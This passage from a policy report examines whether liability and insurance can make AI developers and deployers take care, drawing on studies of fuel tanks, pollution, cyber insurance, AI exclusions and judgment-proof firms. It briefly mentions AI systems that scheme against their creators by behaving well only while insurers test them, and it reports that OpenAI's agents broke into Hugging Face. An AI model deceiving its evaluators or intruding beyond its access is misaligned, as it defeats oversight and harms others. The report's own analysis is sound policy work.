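| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 |
| Illinois (kept its fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 |
| Indiana (kept its fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal technical standards were getting stricter. But Michigan's rate fell by about 1.5 more leaks per 100 facilities than Illinois's did, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's original rate. Over eight years, that comes to more than 3,000 avoided leaks, which would have cost about $400 million to clean up at an average of $125,000 each.

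In the study, about half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from petrol stations that operated throughout the period, which reduced their number of tanks by 16%. The rest came from stations that eventually closed. All three states lost stations at similar rates, but Michigan's leakiest ones closed sooner. The premiums gave owners a good reason to replace old tanks early. For a station with three 25-year-old tanks, doing so a year early would save about $3,300 in premiums, while bringing the expense forward would cost roughly $2,700.

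Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because its leak rate also fell by a larger percentage (61%, against 46% in Illinois). Still, this was one policy change in one state, and Yin and colleagues call for other researchers to repeat the study in states that later closed their funds.

The study shows that insurance with risk-based premiums is safer than insurance without them. It does not show that insurance is safer than no insurance. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) comes closer to addressing that question. It finds that insurance can work for fuel tanks where fines after a leak do not, because small firms can escape the fines by declaring bankruptcy.

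Tank insurers also had an unusually easy job, because engineers understand how steel rusts and an owner can report a tank's age and material on a form. There are no comparable facts about an AI model from which an insurer could estimate the model's chance of causing a disaster.

### Pollution insurance in China

Two studies of Chinese pollution insurance reached opposite conclusions. *Pollution liability insurance and corporate environmental compliance in China* (2026), by Cassidy, Wu and Zhang, examined a rule in Shenzhen that required electroplating and circuit-board manufacturers to buy cover. The study compared these firms with other industries and with a neighbouring city that had no such rule. Environmental violations fell by 0.48 per firm per year, or 72%.

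Only about half of the firms bought insurance as the rule required, yet violations fell among the others too. The study suggests that firms expected their record to affect the premium they would eventually pay. Alternatively, a city that singles out an industry for compulsory insurance may also inspect it more closely. In a 2024 working paper, Cassidy and colleagues found that, among firms covered by the rule, those with insurance committed about 0.09 more violations a year than those without. They found suggestive evidence that moral hazard caused this difference, rather than a tendency for dirtier firms to buy insurance. If so, the effect of moral hazard was much smaller than the overall improvement.

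Chen, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *New evidence of moral hazard*, compared parts of China that adopted pollution insurance at different times. They found that firms put significantly less effort into treating polluted water after the insurance was introduced. The decline was smaller where supervision was strict.

Trout interprets the wider literature as showing that insurance can increase small, frequent pollution but reduces catastrophic pollution, and counts tank leaks as catastrophic. But the average leak in the Michigan study cost $125,000, far below Trout's own $100 million threshold for a catastrophe. The Shenzhen violations were not rare disasters either. A better explanation is that insurance reduces pollution when companies expect to pay for their carelessness. Carelessness raised tank owners' premiums in Michigan, firms in Shenzhen apparently expected it to raise theirs, and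 strict supervision seems to have partly served the same purpose elsewhere in China. The evidence is less relevant to AI catastrophes than Trout suggests, since none of it concerns losses on that scale.

### What happened with cyber insurance

Cyber insurance covers risks much more like those of AI. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, trace this insurance to a 2002 California law that made companies disclose thefts of personal data. Victims began to sue, and companies bought insurance against the lawsuits. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to help the market grow. It hoped insurers would learn which security measures worked and give discounts to companies that used them.

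Schwarcz, a law professor, and Wolff, a cybersecurity scholar, think this hope failed. Insurers mostly assessed customers with long questionnaires, which could show that a company encrypted its data but not whether it did so properly. Most insurers ended up basing premiums on a customer's revenue and industry. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised them, and many customers' premiums doubled or tripled.

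Trout points out that cyber insurance has still been profitable. In 2017 the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet the industry's loss ratio that year was only 32.4%. Trout blames the later losses on the pandemic. That would explain why losses eased afterwards, but not why ransomware claims were already rising in 2019. Besides, insurers can profit overall from premiums that give no customer a reason to improve its security, such as the 2% charge on revenue in the invented example.

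Insurers may have achieved more through conditions than through discounts. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits them with helping to make multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) standard practice. Schwarcz and Wolff reply that a company can adopt it and still forget some old accounts. Such gaps weaken the condition but don't make it useless. Measuring how much safer it made companies would require a comparison like the one in Michigan, between similar companies with and without the requirement.

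### Would AI insurers do any better?

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) expect AI insurers to run into the same problems, starting with a lack of data. Companies rarely have to report AI accidents and have good reasons to keep quiet about them. If a criminal uses a model to write malware, the victim and its insurer may never learn that AI was involved. They make an exception for risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and frequent enough for insurers to study.

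Schwarcz and Wolff also doubt that insurers would carry out serious inspections. Few insurers have the technical staff, and in cyber insurance, customers and brokers pushed for a quick, undemanding process. There is also little agreement on which AI safeguards an insurer should require. An insurer's own claims records may not help, because the lawyers it sends to manage an incident sometimes prefer not to record which safeguards were missing. In the earlier study of hacked companies, lawyers even discouraged written reports. Schwarcz and Wolff fear that AI insurers would likewise pay for lawyers and token safeguards that reduce liability without reducing harm.

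One of their statistics is more encouraging than they suggest. They cite an IBM survey in which 97% of the companies that had suffered a breach of an AI system lacked proper access controls. If companies without a breach usually had these controls, insurers would know to ask for them first. The 97% figure alone can't show this, because companies without a breach may have lacked them too.

Trout published a reply in January 2026. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from a larger market for AI insurance, but says the underlying research was finished before that job began and received no money from the company.

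Trout argues that insurers can make up for the lack of data by testing AI systems directly. Red-teaming, which means attacking a live model to find its weaknesses, is far cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear power plant. Cyber insurers have also moved beyond yearly questionnaires. They now scan customers' systems continuously, get information from cloud companies, and largely agree on a few measures that every customer should have. Evidence from car insurance suggests that monitoring can change behaviour. Trout's longer article cites a study of American drivers who let their insurer track their driving. They were already safer than average, and became 30% safer once the tracking started.

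Testing is most convincing for failures that happen often. An insurer can ask a chatbot ten thousand medical questions and count the dangerous answers, but it can't measure the chance of a $10 billion accident this way. If five developers each had a 2% annual chance of causing one, the insurer would expect one accident every ten years, or one every twenty if they all bought a safeguard that halved the risk. It would need many decades of claims to tell those two rates apart. Tests could show whether the safeguard blocks known attacks, but someone would still have to guess how often attackers will try something new. Trout concedes that AI could become as hard to insure as cybercrime if systems scheme against their creators, since such a system might behave well only while the insurer was testing it.

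Trout argues that even if insurers can't judge individual models, crude premiums will slow the race between developers and give the industry as a whole a reason to prove its products safe. Premiums could plausibly slow the race, since a premium that rises with sales discourages growth. But the incentive to prove safety has the same free-rider problem as a shared reputation. Everyone's premium would depend on the average developer's risk, so each developer could leave the safety work to others.

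For catastrophic risks, Trout relies on a specialised insurer, preferably a mutual owned by the developers. Their engineers know the most about the technology, and each company would have to help pay for the others' accidents. A mutual answers the objection that insurers lack expertise better than the objection that they lack data, because the developers don't know the probability of a catastrophe either.

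The two sides partly agree. Trout accepts that insurers sometimes pay lawyers to hide evidence and that only legislation can stop this, by requiring disclosure and clarifying liability. Schwarcz and Wolff also want mandatory accident reporting, audits and tests, and they admit that regulators would also struggle to decide which safeguards to demand. Congress did not require critical infrastructure companies to report cyberattacks until 2022, twenty years after California's law. Schwarcz and Wolff blame the delay partly on the belief that insurers would collect the data. Reporting rules for AI would be useful whichever side is right about insurers, because regulators and insurers need the same records.

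An insurer can avoid these difficulties by refusing to cover AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) describes American insurers as "regulating by withdrawal". It cites a news report that state officials had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. Withdrawal may discourage some businesses from using AI. For those that use it uninsured, the lack of cover removes the moral hazard that insurance creates, but it also means that no insurer checks their safeguards.

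## What insurers now cover and exclude

When generative AI spread, most business insurance policies did not mention AI. Cover that a policy neither expressly grants nor excludes is called silent cover. Since January 2026, many American insurers have gained permission to remove silent cover by adding AI exclusions. A small group of insurers and start-ups sells affirmative cover, which expressly includes AI losses. This market is still tiny, and its largest policies pay about $50 million.

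### Which ordinary policies might pay

A company whose AI causes harm would first turn to its existing insurance policies. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* explains that whether a policy pays usually depends on what the victim is suing over, not on the technology.

| Policy | What it usually covers | An AI loss it might pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial general liability | Injury to other people, damage to their property, and "personal and advertising injury" such as defamation | A customer follows AI-written safety instructions and gets hurt |
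| Technology errors and omissions | Customers' losses from a faulty technology product or service | A software company's agent deletes a client's records |
| Cyber | Data breaches, break-ins and the resulting disruption | A hacker gets customers' data out of a chatbot |
| Directors and officers | Claims over how a company's leaders ran it | Investors sue over exaggerated claims about AI |

One accident can involve several of these policies, and insurers are narrowing each type separately, so a company may find that none of them pays for the whole loss. If a policy defines a "user" as only an employee or contractor, the insurer may not have to pay for what a rogue agent does. CSIS reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into the platform Hugging Face in July 2026, a review with input from about 700 security chiefs advised them to check this definition in their cyber and technology policies.

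As of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). The contributors included three of Trout's colleagues at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) and people from the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, and the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI. AIUC, the insurers and the broker would gain directly from a larger market for AI insurance, and the developers could more easily sell to businesses that could insure their use of AI.

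Insurers could hardly price the AI risk they took on through silent cover, meaning policies that neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI. CSIS cites a 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's of London market, in which respondents said insurers collected little data on whether their customers used AI at all. Silent cover therefore creates moral hazard without the monitoring that could offset it.

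### The new exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard wording that most American insurers use. In 2025 it published three versions of an optional exclusion for generative AI, which insurers could attach to their policies from January 2026.

| Form | What it removes if the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | All three kinds of harm in a general liability policy: bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
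| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, from separate cover for products sold and work completed |

CG 35 08, one of the Insurance Services Office forms titled *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for any injury or property damage "arising out of 'generative artificial intelligence'". The definition includes any machine-learning system "with the ability to create content or responses", such as computer code.

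Suppose a furniture company uses a chatbot to write instructions for fixing a bookcase to a wall. The instructions name the wrong screws, and the bookcase falls on a child. Under an ordinary general liability policy, the insurer would pay the company's lawyers and any damages up to the policy limit. If CG 40 47 were attached to the policy, the insurer could refuse to pay either. CG 40 48 would not affect this claim, but it would remove cover if the chatbot had written an advertisement that defamed a rival.

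The company in this example does not sell AI, and the phrase "arising out of" could extend the exclusion to uses of AI that are even more incidental. The insurance broker Gallagher warns in *What construction companies should know* that CG 40 47 may apply when AI is only one contributing factor. Rosanes (2026) writes in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that a builder who used AI for a single estimate on an otherwise conventional job could lose cover for a later claim.

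Courts may limit how far AI exclusions reach. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, written from the policyholder's side, notes that courts interpret exclusions narrowly and reject readings that would leave a policy covering almost nothing. An insurer also generally has to defend a whole lawsuit if its policy might cover any part of it. Policyholders can also argue that their older policies covered AI, because insurers added an exclusion in 2026.

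Some insurers have gone further than ISO. W.R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion, for directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies, applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". Policyholder Pulse notes that Berkley's broad definition of AI could cover automated tools that companies used for years before chatbots. Because the exclusion includes "alleged" use, a weak accusation about AI could be enough for the insurer to refuse a claim. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes another exclusion for claims "in any way involving" generative AI, but adds that companies can often negotiate such terms.

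ISO confirmed in July 2026 that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents, according to CSIS. The existing definition probably covers most agents, because they run on language models that produce text and code. With a separate exclusion, insurers would not have to argue that the definition applies to agents.

State regulators have approved most of these requests. By the end of July 2026, the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage had found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions, up from none in mid-2025, and 2,369 were in force. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed by April. The count does not support that headline because it measures filings, not policies, and a single filing could affect thousands of customers or none. AIG, for example, says it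 has no current plans to use its exclusion.

CSIS also cites a table published in October 2025 by the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank. It compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of corporate insurance and marks about 80% of the combinations "Excluded". That figure overstates the gap in coverage because a company needs only one of the eight policies to pay. It also counts exclusions that don't depend on AI. For example, an employment policy would never have covered a patent claim. When the table was published, companies could still insure against physical injuries from defective AI, privacy breaches and discrimination by hiring tools, though the ISO forms have since made coverage for physical injuries uncertain.

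### What affirmative cover offers

Standalone AI policies have limits of $2 million to $50 million and cost from a few hundred to several hundred thousand dollars a year, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. A $50 million policy would cover 0.5% of the $10 billion accident in the earlier example.

The insurers differ widely in what they check. Munich Re, which has sold AI cover since 2018, agrees a target with the customer, such as a maximum error rate, and pays if the model misses it. It ran its own tests on one mortgage-screening tool before insuring it. AIUC, which offers the $50 million limit, publishes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that combines an outside audit with repeated attempts to make the agent misbehave. Beazley asks customers structured questions about how they govern their AI.

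Testudo, which launched its policy in January 2026, promised not to require "invasive, time-consuming audits" (Big "I", *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*). The policy covers injuries, property damage, defamation and data leaks caused by models its customers did not build, but Testudo said it would not yet insure the developers of those models. If customers can get similar cover without an audit, insurers that demand one will find it harder to compete, as happened in cyber insurance.

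AXA XL's cyber policy add-on covers companies that build or run their own generative models, but not those that only use a service such as ChatGPT. An insurer can examine a model that its customer controls, but a typical small business doesn't control one.

Trout and colleagues want insurers to base prices on regular tests of agents and on the customer's safeguards rather than on past claims, because the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. They hope model developers will eventually supply insurers with data on how customers use their models. This would make monitoring cheaper, but developers would have to share data that might show their own models were at fault.

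The report predicts that insurers could offer policies with limits in the billions by 2030 if they pool their data and agree on standards. Those limits would be at least twenty times today's highest. Erin Kenneally, whose start-up sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, says in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that most companies have not yet bought AI-specific policies, and that standard cybersecurity controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. If that figure is even roughly right, insurers cannot simply reuse their cyber questionnaires.

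### One faulty model, thousands of claims

Insurers set low coverage limits partly because a defect in one provider's model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once, a problem that better testing of each customer would not solve. According to Trout and colleagues, more than 80% of deployments depend on just three model providers.

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies that each pay $1 million, and each customer has a 1% chance of a claim in any year. The insurer expects to pay $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, the total will rarely exceed $130 million. Now suppose every customer uses the same model, and only a defect in that model can cause a claim. The expected cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other.

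Real cases would fall in between. If claims by any two customers have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the yearly total, which measures how far it typically strays from the average, is

m√(Np(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)),

where m is the payment per claim, N the number of policies and p the chance of a claim. With no correlation, this comes to about $10 million. A correlation of only 0.01 raises it to $100 million, as much as the insurer expects to pay in an average year. Insurers normally make their results more predictable by selling more policies. Here, selling ten times as many would leave the standard deviation about as large as the expected claims.

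This differs from cyber insurance only in degree. CSIS contrasts the two on the grounds that a breach at one company does not automatically spread to others with the same software. But the NotPetya attack hit many companies at once, and CSIS itself compares a faulty AI model to the 2024 CrowdStrike software outage.

Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at model providers for now. A company that runs a chatbot could then insure against its own mistakes in setting it up, but not against a defect in the underlying model. The insurer would need detailed logs to tell the two apart after an accident. The exclusion would also leave the company with a risk that the model's developer is better placed to reduce, although the company could still choose a more reliable model or keep a backup from another provider.

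Deployers can recover little of this loss from the developer. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees that customer paid over the previous 12 months, and CSIS reports that other providers offer comparable terms. The main exception is for claims that a model's output infringes someone's intellectual property. These contracts do not bind injured third parties, who can still sue the developer.

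### What cover the developers have

According to CSIS, the *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had insurance cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Anthropic's copyright settlement with authors cost $1.5 billion, five times that amount. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not pay the full cost of the settlement.

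Both companies have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. Large technology companies already use them for some cyber and platform risks. A captive can set money aside for claims and buy further cover from reinsurers, which insure other insurers. Without that cover, the developer still pays for its own losses, and no outsider has a reason to check its safeguards.

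Anthropic warned in its 2026 prospectus that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The article also reports that the company disclosed that its directors' and officers' insurance was becoming more expensive and that it had promised to compensate other parties with no upper limit. Companies tend to list risks generously in a prospectus, so the warning is not an estimate. However, Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that arranged OpenAI's cover, also said the industry did not yet have enough capacity for model providers.

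A low policy limit also affects which accidents an insurer tries to prevent. An insurer with a $300 million limit loses as much from a $300 million accident as from a $10 billion one. The $30 million safeguard in the earlier example cuts the yearly chance of the $10 billion accident by one percentage point, which saves the insurer only $3 million a year, so the insurer has little reason to offer a large discount for it. It would gain more by preventing five ordinary product claims of $20 million each, which would cost it $100 million. The developer still bears the remaining $9.7 billion of the larger loss, if it has the money, so insurance barely weakens its reason to buy the safeguard.

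### What an exclusion does to care

An exclusion leaves the company to bear the whole loss, which can make it more careful. Suppose a chain of clinics uses AI to decide which patients need urgent care, and each year there is a 1% chance of a mistake that leads to a $20 million claim. Having nurses check the decisions would cost $60,000 a year and halve that chance. If the chain has no cover for these claims, the checks are worth paying for because they reduce its expected losses by $100,000 a year.

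| The clinics' insurance | What the checks save the clinics each year | Do they pay for the checks? |
|---|---|---|
| Silent cover, with a premium that ignores AI | $0 | No |
| An exclusion, and enough money to pay the claim | $100,000 | Yes |
| An exclusion, but only $4 million to lose | $20,000 | No |
| An exclusion that the clinics have not noticed | $0, as far as they know | No |
| Affirmative cover that requires the checks | Their insurance depends on the checks | Yes, if they buy the policy |

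An unnoticed exclusion is especially bad for patients, because the clinics take no more care than before and may be unable to pay after an accident. Unnoticed exclusions may be common. Kenneally says many companies have lost AI cover without knowing it, and the chief executive of the broker Marsh warned in October that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Both sell services that confused customers might buy, but the filings make the warning plausible.

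Exclusions could also make AI accidents harder to count. An insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, so a policyholder has a reason not to keep records of where it used AI. Victims want a defendant whose insurer will pay, so their lawyers have a reason to leave AI out of the complaint. Insurers would then have even less of the data they say they need to offer cover.

Some companies will respond by using less AI. CSIS argues that for many businesses an uninsurable activity is effectively prohibited, and Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their adoption of AI because they were concerned about errors and malfunctions. Using less AI reduces harm if companies give up dangerous uses, but a blanket exclusion discourages harmless uses just as much. Companies with few assets may be the least discouraged, because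 they have little to lose from a large claim.

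## Firms that cannot pay the damages they cause

A court can order a company to pay $10 billion, but victims can collect only what the company has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this limit affects a company's behaviour before any accident happens. A judgment-proof company, which lacks the assets to pay the damages a court could award, loses everything whether the harm is twice its assets or a hundred times as large. If its assets are A and the harm is H, it chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise

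x + p(x) × min(A, H),

where p(x) is the probability of an accident and min(A, H) is the smaller of the two amounts. When A is smaller than H, the company spends too little on care, and the poorer it is, the less it spends.

The uninsured developer in the running example has only $2 billion to lose, so it declines the safeguard, which costs $30 million a year but saves it only $20 million. The developer also has too little reason to give up dangerous activities. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because the utility can't lose more than its $100 million.

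A negligence rule can give a company like this a stronger incentive than strict liability does. Under strict liability, the $2 billion developer must pay after an accident even if it bought the safeguard, so buying it only halves the expected payments, from $40 million a year to $20 million. Under negligence, a developer that buys the safeguard isn't liable, so it saves the full $40 million and buys it. This weakens Weil's case for strict liability for frontier AI. But negligence has this advantage only if a careless developer must pay for every accident. If courts charge it only for the accidents that the safeguard would have prevented, the safeguard saves $20 million under either rule, and the developer doesn't buy it.

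### When a poor company spends too much on care

*Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (Beard, 1990) showed that a company facing possible bankruptcy may take too much care instead of too little. Shavell's model treats care as effort, which doesn't use up the company's money. In practice, care often costs money. If an accident bankrupts the company, its creditors would have taken that money anyway, so they in effect pay for part of the company's care.

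Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, put a figure on this discount. A dollar of care costs the company only 1 − p(x) dollars, so it keeps spending until

−p′(x)(A − x) = 1 − p(x).

If an accident has a 50% chance, care effectively costs the developer half its price. If the chance is 1%, a $30 million safeguard effectively costs $29.7 million, and the assets a developer needs before it will buy the safeguard fall from $3 billion to $2.97 billion. The exception therefore hardly matters for rare catastrophes. Trout adds that the exception applies only to care that makes an accident less likely, not to care that makes it less severe.

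### Do companies really behave this way?

Companies can make themselves judgment-proof on purpose. *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) examines work that exposes people to diseases that appear many years later. The damages may be very large, and the delay gives a company time to move the dangerous tasks into a separate firm with few assets. Ringleb and Wiggins link changes in American liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in how many small corporations entered risky industries.

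A later study of toxic releases, *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, only partly supports Ringleb and Wiggins. It compared American states that introduced strict liability for pollution at different times. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, as they would expect, but the number of small firms did not necessarily grow. The study also found that strict liability made releases less frequent and less severe, even though some firms could escape it.

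In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court made it harder to charge a parent company for cleaning up its subsidiary's pollution. Some regional appeals courts had previously given parents less protection, so the ruling changed the law only for parents in those regions. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared subsidiaries whose parents gained protection with other subsidiaries, before and after the ruling. They found that the subsidiaries of newly protected parents increased their toxic emissions by 5% to 9%. These subsidiaries invested less in preventing pollution but did not produce more, and the less solvent ones drove the increase in emissions. Sussman (2019), in *Discussion*, a commentary on the study, puts the fall in production-related pollution control at 15% to 17%.

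The effect on emissions is modest, but these plants still faced environmental regulators and could lose their own assets. An AI developer whose safety work is mostly voluntary might reduce that work more than the plants reduced their pollution controls.

One remedy is to require firms to buy private cover for damage they could not pay for themselves, as a 2001 Texas law did for oil and gas producers. The state phased in the requirement from March 2002, as each producer's annual licence came up for renewal. Producers could not choose their renewal month, so Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, could compare similar companies that became subject to the rule at different times. The table combines several of Boomhower's results. An orphan well is one that a departing company leaves for someone else to clean up.

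| Outcome | Change after the requirement |
|---|---|
| Share of producers leaving the industry during the first year | Up 5 to 7 percentage points |
| Orphan wells left by departing producers, per lease | Down 65% |
| Violations of water-protection rules | Down about 24% |
| Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well) per active drilling rig | Down 69%, or 51% relative to Louisiana |
| Output of the smallest 80% of producers | Down about 5% |

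About 28% of the smallest fifth of producers left that year, compared with 17% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the share stayed at 7%. *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) notes that small drillers committed fewer violations after the law, while large drillers' violations barely changed, and that the small drillers with the worst records left the market. So the law worked partly by pushing out careless companies, as private insurance did with Michigan's leakiest petrol stations. Larger producers with better records took over most of the lost output.

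The blowout result is less certain than the others because it relies on statewide totals, which can't show whether the small companies accounted for the fall in blowouts.

The requirement did not solve the problem permanently. *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars* (Cowan, 2026) reports that the bill for cleaning up the state's orphan wells has reached a record $202 million, because there are more wells, they are deeper, and the work costs more. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman) found that producers often transfer low-earning wells to companies with lower revenue. Those wells go on to produce similar amounts, but their new owners are less likely to plug them. Requiring each company to have some cover is therefore not enough if a rich owner can transfer a liability to a poor one for less than the cleanup would cost.

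### Which AI companies could not pay?

A company may be able to pay for one accident but not another. According to Trout, the NotPetya cyberattack cost about $10 billion worldwide and the 2024 CrowdStrike outage tens of billions, while COVID-19 cost the United States alone about $16 trillion. The table shows how much of a loss a company's owners could bear, at most, if courts held the company liable for all of it. The first two companies are invented. The third has OpenAI's value as reported in the press in May 2026.

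| Most the owners could lose | $1.5 billion loss | $10 billion loss | $16 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million (a start-up) | 3% | 0.5% | Almost nothing |
| $2 billion (the developer in the example) | 100% | 20% | 0.01% |
| $852 billion (OpenAI) | 100% | 100% | 5% |

The OpenAI row uses market value, which is what investors think the whole company is worth. For an AI developer, this mostly reflects the profits they expect in future. Cash is what the company could pay out immediately, although it may have promised much of it to suppliers of computing power. In court, victims can claim the company's cash and equipment, and a share of the business itself if it goes bankrupt, but lenders with a claim on particular chips or buildings are normally paid first from those assets. Limited liability also protects the shareholders' other property.

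Market value matters most for deterrence, because it is what the owners would lose if damages bankrupted the company. The owners of a business worth $852 billion would sell new shares to pay a $10 billion award rather than let creditors take the business. The largest developers therefore don't look judgment-proof for losses of that size. If they neglect the safeguard, the race for market share or the difficulty of proving a claim is a more likely reason than inability to pay. But no developer could pay for a loss as large as that of COVID-19, and no insurer could cover the rest.

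Whether victims get paid depends on what the company has left after the accident. An accident that leads to a $10 billion claim may also drive away customers, and Trout warns that a collapse in investor confidence could by itself leave AI companies unable to pay. The owners might then lose far more than $10 billion while the victims received little. Fear of losing the company still gives owners a reason to take care, but a weaker one if the company has already lost much of its value for other reasons. If investors cut a developer's value from $100 billion to $2 billion because its latest model disappointed them, the safeguard's yearly value to the owners falls from $100 million to $20 million, when they are also desperate for a successful launch.

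Anthropic has already absorbed its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Its flotation in late 2026 affects the cash it holds, the amount its owners stand to lose and the amount it could raise after an accident. Selling new shares brings in cash, which victims could later claim if the company hasn't spent it. If the share price then rises, the owners have more to lose, but the company has no more cash. A listed company can also raise money more easily after an accident, although only at the price that frightened investors will pay.

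Start-ups are much more likely to be judgment-proof. A company that builds agents on another developer's AI model may own little besides its software, so a few ordinary injury claims could bankrupt it. In Miceli and Segerson's economic model, victims don't sue if both sides' legal costs would use up the company's assets, and a company with so few assets takes no care. Victims could sue the developer of the underlying AI model instead, but they would have to show that it shares the blame.

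A rich developer could shield its assets from damages claims by moving its riskiest work, such as testing agents that can break into computers, to a subsidiary with few assets. Courts can still hold a parent company liable for its own carelessness, so the parent is best protected when the subsidiary runs the project itself. Akey and Appel's results suggest that the subsidiary would then spend less on precautions.

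Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, create a problem like that of orphan wells. The developer may earn nothing from most uses, so its assets don't grow with the number of people who could misuse the model. It may also have spent its money or closed by the time the harm occurs. A new owner can plug an abandoned well, but nobody can recall a model from every computer that holds a copy. Victims may also be unable to collect from a rich developer that is abroad and has no assets in their country.

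### Minimum assets or compulsory insurance?

A government could refuse to let a company develop powerful AI unless it had enough assets to pay for an accident. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares this rule with compulsory insurance. An asset requirement keeps out the companies with the least to lose, which are also the most careless. It does not make the remaining companies more careful, and it excludes some that would do more good than harm. Shavell's earlier article describes a chemical plant that could cause millions of dollars of damage but has an expected loss of only $100,000. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would shut out an owner who could easily pay $100,000 for the risk.

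In the running example, a requirement of just over $3 billion would ensure that every licensed developer bought the safeguard. But a developer that only just met the requirement would expect to pay about $30 million a year towards the remaining $100 million of harm. It would therefore keep running a system that gains $80 million for the company and its customers, even though that is less than the harm.

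Compulsory insurance can correct both problems, but its effect on care depends on whether the insurer can tell if the safeguard is in place. The table shows what the safeguard would save the $2 billion developer each year under different requirements. The figures assume that the insurer charges exactly the expected loss, and they ignore Beard's discount.

| Cover the law requires | Saving if the insurer can price the safeguard | Saving if it can't |
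|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | $20 million |
| $5 billion | $68.5 million | $19 million |
| $9 billion | $100 million | $10 million |
| $10 billion | $100 million | $0 |

If an insurer can adjust its premium for the safeguard, slightly more than $1 billion of cover would make the safeguard worth buying. That is still more than three times the $300 million that OpenAI reportedly had in 2025.

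If the insurer can't observe the developer's precautions, insurance makes the developer less careful, and how much less depends on how much of the harm the policy covers. A $10 billion accident would still bankrupt a developer with $2 billion in assets and a $5 billion policy, because the victims would be owed another $5 billion. The developer takes slightly less care only because it has spent $100 million of its assets on the premium and so has less to lose. Shavell calls this premium-related moral hazard. Ordinary moral hazard becomes the main effect when the policy covers nearly all the harm, because the developer then keeps most of its assets after an accident.

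Even if the insurer knew nothing about the safeguard, full cover would still make the developer switch off the harmful system, because the premium would be more than the system earned. Compulsory insurance can therefore help despite an ignorant insurer if the main danger is that companies build systems they should not build. If the systems are worth having but need careful handling, Shavell shows that an asset requirement may be better, because it doesn't weaken the incentives of the companies that meet it. Schwarcz and Wolff's doubts about whether insurers can judge AI safeguards therefore also support requiring assets instead.

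Asset requirements for AI developers would favour the few companies that are already rich. A legislature would also have to decide which assets count. Shares in the developer itself should not count, since the accident that creates the liability could also make them worthless. Money held in a trust would be safer, but the company could not use it for other purposes.

Shavell argues that neither requirement makes much sense for harm to customers who understand the risk, so the case for both is strongest when the harm is to third parties.

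### Making parents, investors and lenders pay

The law could also let victims claim against a richer party with influence over the company, such as its parent company. Shavell expects this to increase care when the richer party can see what the company is doing, since a parent that might have to pay will insist on precautions. Pollution increased after *Bestfoods*, which suggests that the threat of parent liability had been limiting it.

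Among an AI developer's owners, a parent company is the easiest to justify holding liable, because it appoints the developer's managers and can inspect its work. A venture capital firm with a seat on the board may know nearly as much. Someone who owns a few shares through a pension fund knows nothing about the developer's safeguards and couldn't change them, so making small shareholders liable would mainly discourage them from investing.

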